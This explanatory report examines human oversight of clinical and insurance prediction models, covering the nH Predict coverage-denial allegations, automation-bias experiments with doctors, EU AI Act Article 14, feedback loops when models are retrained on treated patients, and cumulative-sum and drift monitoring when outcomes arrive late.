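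Reversals are also an imperfect sign of error. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when an appeal reaches an administrative law judge. If so, some reversals show only that the company chose not to argue. Insurers reversed many denials before UnitedHealth adopted the tool, too. American Hospital Association's *OIG* (2018) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of their own denials on appeal between 2014 and 2016.

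HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US health department, gives newer and better figures on appeals. It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. According to Connole's summary, the insurers denied 12% of requests, patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. At these rates, 100,000 denials would produce 17,100 reversals, so at least 17% of all denials would not survive an appeal, compared with 0.18% in the first example. The share of appeals that succeeded is almost the same in both cases, so most of the difference comes from how many people appealed.

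According to that report, UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials. The figure doesn't measure nH Predict, because the company says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, but it suggests that something was wrong with the initial decisions. Healthcare Dive gives reversal rates of only 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, so appeals do not succeed automatically. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. That may be a reason for insurers to check requests, but it doesn't explain why they reversed nearly all the appealed denials.

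A 90% reversal rate would therefore justify a review even though it is not the error rate. The insurer could have independent doctors review the full records of 400 denials chosen at random from the 99,800 untested ones. From their findings, it could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points, and this would cost far less than reopening every case.

### Did a correction ever reach the model?

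A successful appeal restores one patient's coverage. UnitedHealth accepts that the independent organisations hearing the early appeals can overturn a denial, but the plaintiffs say no appeal body can order an insurer to stop using nH Predict. They also allege that staff were told to issue a new denial immediately after each successful appeal, which UnitedHealth denies.

Glennette Kell's case, as the plaintiffs describe it, suggests that winning an appeal may not protect a patient from another denial. Kell had emergency surgery on her leg in August 2023, and UnitedHealth stopped covering her nursing care in mid-September. An appeal body restored the coverage on 27 September, but UnitedHealth had sent a second denial the day before, and it notified her of another on 5 October. This time the appeal body agreed with the insurer, although Kell still could not walk. Her need for care might have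 changed in those two weeks, but she had to argue for coverage again.

It is not publicly known whether any reversal, or any coordinator's decision to allow a longer stay, ever changed nH Predict's later estimates. The March order may bring some evidence because it covers documents about nH Predict from UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, though it does not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code. The board's documents could show whether anyone counted reversals and asked what they implied about the tool.

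The alleged 1% target would have made that harder to find out. If nH Predict estimates 14 days and the patient leaves on day 14 because payment has stopped, the estimate looks accurate in the record. If staff disagreed with an estimate but followed it anyway, a review board would have no override to count.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

UnitedHealth's defence depends on physicians making up their own minds. Researchers have tested how well doctors do this by knowingly giving them wrong advice. Automation bias then appears as a drop in the doctors' accuracy.

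*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Half the doctors received advice without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Doctors averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning with the error-free advice and 73% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

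Every group in the trial received training, so the trial cannot show whether training helped, only that 20 hours of it did not solve the problem. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is now old, but its age matters less here because the researchers chose the errors themselves and measured how the doctors responded to them.

Experience seems to help somewhat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among the most experienced. These figures probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare it with right advice rather than with no advice, and some of the images may have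 been difficult anyway.

Explanations have helped clinicians less than hoped. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of sudden breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, which should have exposed the biased model. That model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference between 9.1 and 11.3 could easily have been chance.

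Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, three of them with fake AI results. When the AI result wrongly indicated no abnormality, they missed 33% of abnormalities, against 3% without AI. The share fell to 21% when the AI results also outlined the areas flagged as suspicious. Only four of the images had this kind of error, so the exact percentages mean little.

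None of these four experiments tested whether a warning displayed beside the advice would help. They may overstate the problem, because a doctor with a real patient can order another test or wait a day. They may also understate it, because the researchers made errors far more common than they would be in a system anyone would buy, and people may check less carefully when the advice is nearly always right.

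A physician at an insurer also works for a company with an interest in the decision. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a report for the European Commission in which people overseeing algorithmic decisions intervened correctly only about half the time, mainly because they wanted to comply with their organisation's goals. If UnitedHealth did set a 1% target, training its staff to recognise automation bias would not have removed the pressure to meet it.

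### Four ways to organise human oversight

The most common arrangement is for a person to approve each decision. WISeR, a US government pilot that uses AI to check some requests for Medicare treatment in six states, requires licensed clinicians to make every decision not to pay. The reviewer needs the patient's full record and enough time to read it, and should ideally reach a view before seeing the system's recommendation. Otherwise, approval can become a formality. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary critical of insurers, describes a separate lawsuit alleging that a system at the insurer Cigna let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the digital rights group EFF alleges WISeR's denial rates are too high and has sued for records that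 would show how the pilot performs.

Reviewing a random sample takes much less work, so the reviewers can spend longer on each case. They need complete records for both challenged and unchallenged cases, and preferably should not know what the system recommended. Unlike appeals, such a review can estimate how often the system is wrong. But it helps patients outside the sample only if somebody acts on the result. It can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. If one patient in 200 has a condition that the system always gets wrong, a sample of 400 will contain only about two such patients.

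An organization can investigate the system itself once staff have overridden it a set number of times. This requires someone to see all the overrides together, with the reasons for them and the number of decisions they came from. The choice of trigger can determine whether an investigation happens at all. In the example of 100,000 denials, a rule that started an investigation after 200 reversals would never have taken effect, because there were only 180. A rule based on the share of appeals that succeed would have taken effect almost at once. Counting overrides also fails if staff have reasons not to make them. If an employer punishes people for deviating from predictions, a low count may show only that staff are avoiding punishment.

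Of these arrangements, only the authority to switch the system off can stop every further error at once. Whoever holds it needs figures on the system's overall performance and a fallback, which is a procedure fixed in advance for when the system fails or cannot be trusted. Michigan Medicine used this authority when it paused its sepsis alerts in 2020. An insurer with 2,000 coordinators who plan their reviews around a tool would find it harder to switch that tool off unless they could schedule the reviews another way. The authority is also of little use if the people who see the failures do not have it. Appeal bodies see wrong denials every day but, by the plaintiffs' account, can only restore benefits, while the executives who could withdraw nH Predict may never read an appeal.

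These arrangements can make up for one another's weaknesses. Checking a sample of decisions finds errors that nobody appealed, and an escalation rule requires someone with authority to review them. Only approval of each decision can protect a particular patient before a denial takes effect, so it is worth keeping even if reviewers miss many errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, once the relevant duties apply. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any given case, and to stop the system. The article specifically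 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules cover approval of individual decisions and the power to switch a system off. Article 14 does not require anyone to review a sample of unchallenged decisions or count overrides, though the Act has separate duties on monitoring systems after release. Asking overseers to be aware of automation bias also seems unlikely to be enough, since doctors in the Pakistan trial who were trained to evaluate AI output critically still did worse when the advice was wrong.

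In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that such requirements can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies then give false assurance, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the human overseer as the safeguard. If something goes wrong, the overseer may take the blame for a failure that began with the decision to use the system. Even if UnitedHealth's statement that only physicians deny care is true, a patient cannot learn from it how often those physicians are wrong.

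One reply is that poor oversight is still better than none. Kell regained her coverage for a while only because an appeal body could overrule the insurer. The Act also supplements Article 14 with separate requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and risk management. These are reasons to reject the claim that oversight is useless, but they don't fully resolve Green's concern about false assurance. An organisation may take less care over the system itself if it believes that a person will catch the errors.

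Green wants agencies to show that their planned human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The experiments with doctors suggest one way to do that, which is to put known errors among the recommendations and count how many the overseers catch. Article 14 could accommodate such a test because it requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

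## When treatment changes the outcomes used to correct a model

Human overseers catch errors one at a time, but a model with fixed parameters keeps making them. Retraining the model on recent patients, as hospitals can do with version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, helps only if those patients' records show whether the old predictions were right. The records may not show this if staff acted on the predictions.

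Treatment feedback occurs when acting on a prediction changes the outcome that people later use to judge or retrain the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level. The record then contains a patient who had the warning signs but came to no harm, which looks the same as a false alarm. A model retrained on many such records will predict a lower risk for the next patient with those signs.

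### A worked example

Suppose a hospital sees 100 similar patients a year, and early treatment reduces the number who have a harmful event from 50 to 25. The hospital trained its model on records from before it had alerts, when nobody treated these patients early, so the model gives each a risk of 50%, which is above the alert threshold of 30%.

In the first year, the model flags all 100 patients, staff treat them all, and 25 have the event. The hospital retrains the model on that year's records, and the model now predicts a risk of 25%. This is below the threshold, so in the second year the model flags nobody, staff treat nobody, and 50 patients have the event. After the next retraining, the predicted risk is 50% again and the alerts resume.

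| Year | Predicted risk | Patients flagged and treated | Events | Risk learned at the next retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 0 | 50 | 50% |

Over four years, 150 patients have the event. If the hospital had never retrained the model, 100 would have. But the original model would have looked wrong every year, predicting 50 events when only 25 happened.

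Training on all records so far, instead of just the latest year's, delays the problem without solving it. If the original data also contained 100 such patients, the predicted risk would fall to 37.5%, 33%, 31% and 30% at the first four retrainings, and the alerts would stop after the fifth.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what repeated retraining does more generally, assuming that each new model fits the latest data perfectly. The first model estimates P(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Its replacement estimates P(y|x, do(ρ₀)), where ρ₀ is the first model's score and "do" means that somebody calculated the score and gave it to people who could act on it. Let h be the function that turns the score staff see into the risk that remains after they have responded. Each new score is then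 h of the previous one:

ρₙ₊₁ = h(ρₙ)

Higher scores lead to more treatment, so h slopes downwards, and h(z) = z for exactly one score z. If the slope at z is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, much as in the table. If staff respond more gradually, the scores can settle at z.

Suppose each percentage point of displayed risk prompts enough treatment to lower the real risk by half a point. Successive models would predict 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31.25%, eventually settling at about 33%. The last model is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the patients do have the event, but only because staff respond to the score. Patients also now get less treatment than they did when the screen showed 50%. Liley and colleagues consider both results undesirable.

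In a hospital's records, treatment feedback looks like concept drift, because patients with the same inputs now have the event less often. The usual response to concept drift is to retrain, but in this case retraining damages the model.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Withholding treatment can also make a model's prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model used to decide who may have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Patients need a predicted chance of survival of at least 10%. A patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant is given a 9% chance, so doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of this, a retrained model puts such patients' chance of survival at 0%, even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them.

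The model in this example looks more accurate the more harm it does. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a similar case in which patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook but benefit most from a therapy. If a hospital reserves the therapy for patients with a better outlook, those with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the model still ranks patients well.

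### Two simulation studies

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop with the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. About 10% of the patients had died. When a model wrongly predicted death, the simulated clinician had a fixed probability of believing it. If the clinician believed it, the patient received palliative care instead of treatment and died. The researchers added these deaths to the data for the next update and left all other outcomes unchanged.

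After each update, the researchers reset the threshold so that the model would wrongly flag 20% of survivors in the data collected so far. Because some of those data were corrupt, the model wrongly flagged more than 20% of survivors in a separate group of test patients. This rate kept rising with further updates when clinicians trusted the model completely. In a logistic regression model, AUROC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, even as more of them crossed the threshold.

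The researchers also compared models over two decades of records. Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. With feedback, the model that was never updated did better.

Older, uncorrupted records gave some protection. In one test, the share of survivors wrongly flagged by a model trained on 100 patients rose from 5% to 25% after 40 new patients. For a model trained on 1,000, it was still 5.1% after 440 new patients. Online learning from only the newest patients was the most vulnerable method. The deterioration was slower when clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement.

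Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Real doctors would rarely withdraw treatment because of one score, and some patients would survive the mistake.

A later study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023), simulated warnings that mostly help, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess and at Mount Sinai in New York. The researchers assumed that staff acted on some share of the correct warnings and prevented the outcome, and they changed the records to match. The models always used a threshold that caught 90% of events, so any decline in performance appeared as more false alarms (lower specificity).

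A model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity the first time it was retrained. The study's preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes how researchers divided the Boston records into ten equal periods and retrained the model after each. If only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. The model would then wrongly flag 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56.

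Some of that drop may come from neglect rather than prevented deaths. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected some patients the model considered safe, so 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive were recorded as deaths instead. If about 10% of patients die, this changes roughly as many outcomes as preventing 5% of the predicted deaths, because there are many more survivors. However, the preprint reports that retraining harmed models even with little or no neglect.

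The researchers then tested what happens when a hospital adds a second model, which predicts death. The first model predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death, so preventing the injury also prevented some deaths and changed the second model's training data. Of the 1,074 deaths in that data, which came from Mount Sinai, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When 5% of correct kidney warnings worked, 18 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. When half of them worked, 185 deaths disappeared and specificity was 0.54. Using one model could therefore make a later one perform worse, and the later model's developers might not think to check whether the kidney warnings were the cause.

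Using both models at once caused a different problem. If a doctor acts on the kidney warning, the patient's condition changes and the existing prediction of death is out of date. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 259 of 23,053 predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, 12,803 did. The simulation counted every such prediction as invalid, although some would still have been right. Hospitals can avoid this by recalculating all the scores after each change in treatment, if they can keep collecting the data.

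Both studies used data from real patients but simulated the clinicians' responses, so they show how retraining can fail but don't measure how often it does. The risk is smaller at hospitals where alerts change care very little. In Michigan, for example, version 1 of the Epic model could rarely have sped up treatment, so it could have had little effect on any outcomes used to retrain it.

### Remedies and their costs

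In the Mount Sinai preprint *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly begin tracking the patients whom predictions affect by recording whether staff followed the advice. He acknowledges that hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had software that could do this.

A hospital with such records could leave the affected patients out when it retrains the model, or add an input that marks them. Neither method fully restored performance in the intensive-care simulations. Leaving patients out removes many of those at highest risk, who are already rare. Models given the extra input relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. Adam and colleagues had more success leaving out everyone the model had flagged, but in the worked example that would leave no patients to learn from.

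Deciding what counts as following the advice is also hard. Most of the sepsis patients whom the Epic model correctly flagged in Michigan got timely antibiotics anyway, so an analyst who knew only that an alert appeared and the patient was treated would wrongly credit the alert with many of those decisions.

Withholding alerts at random avoids this difficulty. The hospital in the worked example could withhold them from 10 of its 100 patients each year, and about 5 of the 10 would have the event. Retraining only on patients without alerts would give the right risk on average. But the 10 patients would have two or three more events than if staff had treated them, and 5 events in 10 patients are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 20% to 80%. To estimate the risk to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need about 100 withheld alerts, which would take ten years and lead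 to 25 extra events.

A model can instead estimate the untreated risk from patients whom doctors chose not to treat. Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach prediction under intervention, because the model estimates what would happen under a particular treatment plan. One technique, inverse probability weighting, gives these untreated patients extra weight so that they represent the whole group. If doctors treated 80 of 100 flagged patients, each of the other 20 counts five times. If 10 of those 20 had the event, the estimated untreated risk is 50%.

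This works only if the 20 were typical. If doctors treated the patients who looked sickest, and the record doesn't capture what they saw, perhaps only 5 of the 20 would have the event. The estimate would be 25%, and the alerts would stop again. If doctors treated everyone, there would be no untreated patients to weight. A randomised trial would solve both problems, but someone would have to run it.

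Liley and colleagues also suggest keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients outside the system whose records the hospital uses for retraining. The set could be a few wards or an entire hospital, so that doctors don't apply what they learn from one patient's alert to a similar patient without one. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole units or hospitals to use the model or not. These trials also measure whether the alerts improve patients' health, but they can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. A hold-out group also has to resemble the patients the model serves. The Epic model's performance varied widely between hospitals, so a held-out hospital may not represent the others.

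Leaving the model alone takes no work and would have been the best choice in the worked example, but not when patients or treatments really change. Vaid and colleagues found no way of updating that worked in every simulation. They advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it there, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The results would depend on the developers' assumptions about how often staff will follow the model's advice and how well treatment will work.

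### Testing for feedback before using a model

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that could detect such effects before anyone trains a model. For each case, the researcher picks a prediction of "event" or "no event" at random, with equal odds, gives it to the people who will act on it, and waits for the outcome. A chi-squared test then compares how often the event happened in the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from the prediction, whereas a good model's real predictions would put the cases already more likely to have the event in one group.

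If the event happens with probability a after a prediction of "no event" and b after a prediction of "event", the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.84 is the value the test statistic must reach for significance at the 5% level. In the worked example a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, so N is about 29. If treatment lowered the risk only from 50% to 45%, N would be about 767. These numbers are optimistic, because at that size the expected result only just reaches significance and the test would miss the effect about half the time. A standard calculation for an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect gives 58 patients per group.

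Gower-Winter and Krempl also applied the test to data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items on its pages at random. In the full data, placement affected clicks on men's items but not on women's. The effect on men's items was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. The researchers suggest that if an effect is too subtle to test for and experiments are costly or unethical, using a model may be inappropriate. That seems too strict when the effect is small enough to do little damage to retraining, though small effects could add up over many updates.

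The test compares averages, so it can miss predictions that help some patients and harm others equally. It also does not account for delayed outcomes. A positive result shows that feedback exists but does not correct the model. The greatest difficulty with using the test in medicine is that doctors would receive deliberately meaningless predictions, including reassurance about patients in danger. Randomly withholding real alerts about some flagged patients allows the same comparison without giving anyone a false prediction.

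### Is it ethical to withhold alerts?

Withholding an alert can still hurt someone. In the worked example, every withheld alert raises a patient's risk from 25% to 50%, and the benefit goes to future patients. A doctor who knew this would have good reason to object.

But hospitals often don't know whether an alert helps. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that records from before an alert existed contain no information on how acting on it would affect outcomes. A high AUROC doesn't show that the alert helps, and alerts can cause harm through unnecessary treatment or by distracting staff from other patients. While the benefit is uncertain, patients without the alert are in the same position as a drug trial's control group, and their doctors can still treat them.

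If staff take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe, patients whose alerts the hospital withheld could be worse off than if the model did not exist, and their outcomes would overstate the risk under ordinary care. Staff therefore need to know that some alerts are withheld, even if they don't know which. Adam and colleagues argue that clinics would not accept randomisation, because doctors would lose trust in a model that gave inconsistent predictions for similar patients. Randomising whole wards instead of individual patients would reduce that problem, since doctors on a ward without alerts would not expect any.

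The best time to randomise is probably when a hospital first introduces a model. Most hospitals can't switch on a new system everywhere at once, so they could draw lots to decide which wards get it first and use the waiting wards for comparison. This withholds little that patients would otherwise have received. If the comparison shows a large benefit, it becomes very hard to defend withholding alerts from high-risk patients any longer. The hospital could then withhold them only from patients just above the threshold, who usually benefit less from treatment, and use the measured benefit to correct the predicted risk for everyone else. In the worked example, staff who knew that treatment halves the risk could double the observed 25% and keep the alerts on. They would need to recheck that effect whenever the treatment changed.

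## Detecting failure when outcomes arrive late

A hospital that has dealt with treatment feedback still has to wait for outcomes. The outcome delay is the time between a recommendation and when someone can tell whether it was right. It may be a few hours for a sepsis alert, but it is 30 days for a prediction that a patient will be readmitted within that time. During the delay, the system keeps making recommendations for new patients in the same way.

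*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital algorithm that predicts whether a patient who is about to go home will return unexpectedly within 30 days. The clinician sees the predicted risk and discharges the patient either with a follow-up appointment five days later or without one. The hospital wants to learn quickly if the predictions get worse, without too many false alarms.

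### The cumulative-sum chart

The methods Feng and colleagues compare are all versions of the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. The chart adds up evidence of failure case by case and raises an alarm when the total gets too high.

Suppose that 10% of the patients the algorithm classifies as safe normally return within 30 days, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 20%. Each return counts as a failure. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 to a running total. A success is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. The total is kept from falling below zero, because a long run of successes would otherwise delay detection of a later rise. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 3. Five failures in a row trigger it, as do six among any 15 consecutive patients.

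When the failure rate is 10%, the average step is −0.037 and the total stays near zero most of the time. If the rate rises to 20%, the average step becomes 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044. At that pace, the total would take roughly 70 cases to reach 3. The true average is about 53 cases, because the floor at zero cancels some of the downward steps.

With 10 such patients a day, 53 cases accumulate in less than a week. But the outcomes arrive 30 days late, and meanwhile the algorithm makes recommendations for about 300 more patients. Most of the delay between the failure and the alarm is therefore spent waiting for outcomes, so a better chart would shorten it only slightly.

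The hospital could shorten the wait by recording whether each patient returns within 10 days instead of 30. If half of all returns normally happen by then, the chart would have to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. That takes about 115 cases instead of 53, but the alarm would come after about three weeks instead of five. Entering each outcome as it arrives wouldn't work, because the hospital learns of a return on day 3 immediately but can only confirm after day 30 that a patient has stayed away. The failures would be entered first and set off a false alarm.

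*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) discusses related methods that estimate final outcomes from early ones. These methods depend on the timing of outcomes staying the same. If follow-up appointments only postponed returns from day 8 to day 12, a 10-day count would show a false improvement.

### Monitoring the readmission algorithm

The simplest chart uses the hospital's recorded outcomes unadjusted, but treatment feedback makes it unreliable. The few high-risk patients whom clinicians discharge without follow-up are probably the less worrying ones, so the algorithm's positive predictive value looks too low. For a similar reason, its negative predictive value, the share of patients predicted not to return who don't, looks too high.

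Feng and colleagues consider three quantities that a hospital could monitor instead, each defined by what would happen to patients under a given treatment:

- The average positive and negative predictive values, which must stay above set levels. These are easy to interpret, and the hospital in the example approved the algorithm on the basis of them.
- The same values within chosen subgroups of patients. This can reveal a failure that the average hides, but the hospital needs more data to set a level for each subgroup, and more comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm.
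- Over-confidence, meaning predicted risks that are more extreme than the real ones. If the algorithm gives a group of patients a risk of 80% and only 70% return, it is over-confident by 10 points. It is equally over-confident if it gives them 10% and 20% return.

The hospital could monitor each quantity in ordinary practice, where clinicians decide who gets follow-up, or assign follow-up partly at random. The six resulting options require different assumptions.

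| Quantity monitored | Follow-up assigned at random | Clinicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity | Positivity and exchangeability |
| Predictive values by subgroup | Positivity | Positivity and exchangeability |
| Over-confidence | Neither | Exchangeability |

Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving either treatment. Exchangeability means that the records contain everything that affects both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. Predictive values need positivity because the chart corrects them with inverse probability weighting, which can't account for a treatment that no patient of some kind receives. If clinicians choose the treatment, the hospital must finish a preliminary study of how they choose before it can start monitoring. Positivity is also more likely to fail when the algorithm is accurate, since clinicians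 have less reason to depart from its advice.

Detecting over-confidence does not require weights, because the algorithm predicts a risk for each treatment and the chart can compare the prediction for the treatment a patient received with that patient's outcome.

### How the options compared

Feng and colleagues tested the options on simulated patients. After the 500th patient, they suddenly changed the real risks by 10 or 20 percentage points under one of the two treatments. The change affected either all patients, a subgroup that the charts were tracking, or a subgroup that only partly overlapped with it. These choices gave 12 scenarios. They set the alarm levels to allow a 10% chance of any false alarm over 4,000 patients, or a little over a year at 10 patients a day.

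The uncorrected chart was the fastest of all to detect a change that affected every patient, but only because the measured positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began to follow the algorithm. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

Among the corrected charts, the one for over-confidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Its advantage tended to grow when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Either average or subgroup predictive values ranked second, depending on how widespread the failure was and whether it fell within a known subgroup. The comparison favored the charts for these two measures, because the researchers gave them more sensitive alarm levels than they would normally have had.

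Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the failure concerned patients with follow-up, because more patients received follow-up in the randomised data, but it slowed detection when the failure concerned patients without follow-up. Randomised and non-randomised data performed about equally well for detecting over-confidence.

Feng and colleagues conclude that monitoring over-confidence in ordinary practice is a reasonable choice for this algorithm. It doesn't require randomisation or a preliminary study. But staff will find the measure harder to interpret, and an algorithm that was poorly calibrated from the start could set off the alarm without having deteriorated, so the hospital might have to recalibrate it before monitoring begins.

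The simulation also favoured this option because the simulated clinicians chose treatments using only the algorithm's predictions, which guaranteed exchangeability. A real clinician may book follow-up because a patient seems confused or lives alone, and the record may not mention either. The simulation made each outcome available almost immediately, so a real hospital would have to add 30 days to every detection time.

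### Monitoring without outcomes

While a hospital waits for outcomes, it can look for changes in the algorithm's inputs or scores. Guan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to compare a recent period with a reference period and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a chosen limit. The hospital can compare several features of the scores, including the algorithm's confidence and how often it predicts each outcome.

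Banks often use the population stability index for this. To calculate it, they divide cases into groups, find each group's share of cases in the old period (b) and the new one (a), and add up (a − b) × ln(a/b) over the groups. A common rule treats a total above 0.2 as a significant change, but Solozobov points out that the rule has no theoretical basis or known error rate. When Covid-19 arrived, the share of patients with an Epic sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21%, and nurses complained. An index based only on whether patients had an alert would have come to 0.12, too low for the rule to flag the change. Dividing the scores into more groups might have pushed the index over the limit, but the index still could not have shown whether the scores were wrong.

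Another method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model flags 100 patients and gives each a 90% risk, about 90 of the flags should be correct. The hospital can make this estimate on the day of the predictions. The method still works when the mix of patients changes, as long as the model stays calibrated. For example, if more borderline patients arrive and the average predicted risk among those flagged falls to 70%, the estimated accuracy correctly falls to 70% too.

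Concept drift defeats this method. Let f(x) be the model's predicted risk for a patient with inputs x, and let y = 1 mean that the event happens. Then, among the flagged patients:

estimated positive predictive value = average of f(x)

true positive predictive value = average of P(y = 1|x)

The two averages agree as long as the model is calibrated. Suppose a new home-nursing service keeps many of these patients out of hospital, so that only 60 of the 100 return. P(y = 1|x) has fallen, but the patients' inputs and the model's scores are the same, so the estimate remains 90% while the true figure is 60%. The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are still right, which is what the hospital needs to check.

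### A failure that left the inputs unchanged

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated a failure of this kind. They trained a classifier on survey data about technology workers' mental health to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment. One input, whether mental health problems interfered with the person's work, influenced the predictions much more than any other.

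The researchers then built a statistical model of how the survey's answers depend on one another and used it to generate new respondents. Over 20 steps, they halved the strength of the link between interference with work and seeking treatment, to represent workers who still struggled but increasingly tried to help themselves. The frequency of each answer to the other questions stayed the same, so the change was pure concept drift.

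The classifier's precision (positive predictive value) fell from 0.78 to 0.69. In 50 repetitions, precision dropped below 0.70 for at least three steps in a row once the link had weakened by an average of about a third (95% interval, 21% to 44%).

None of the input monitors gave a reliable alarm. One compared the distribution of each of the 22 inputs with the original data and raised an alert if any differed by more than a set amount. It raised alerts at 14 of the 21 measurements, starting when precision was still 0.78, but raised none at two later measurements when precision had fallen below 0.68. Since the simulation had not altered the inputs, these alerts were sampling noise. Statistical tests on the three most influential inputs and a method that looks for unusual combinations of inputs both found nothing. An estimate based on the classifier's confidence would have failed too, because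 the same inputs produce the same scores.

The failure was easy to see when outcomes were available. The researchers assumed 300 predictions a day, which makes each step about 1.7 days long, and raised an alarm whenever precision fell more than five points below its starting value.

| Outcome delay | First alarm | Further predictions made during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Step 6 (day 10) | 0 |
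| One week | Step 10 (day 17) | 2,000 |
| One month | None within 20 steps | 9,000 |
| One year | None within 20 steps | 109,500 |

The alarms were missing partly because the simulation covered only about 33 days. With a one-month delay, the alarm would have come at step 24, around day 40. But a one-year delay is arguably the most realistic for this outcome, according to Lafrance and colleagues, and with that delay the classifier would have made more than 100,000 further predictions before the alarm came.

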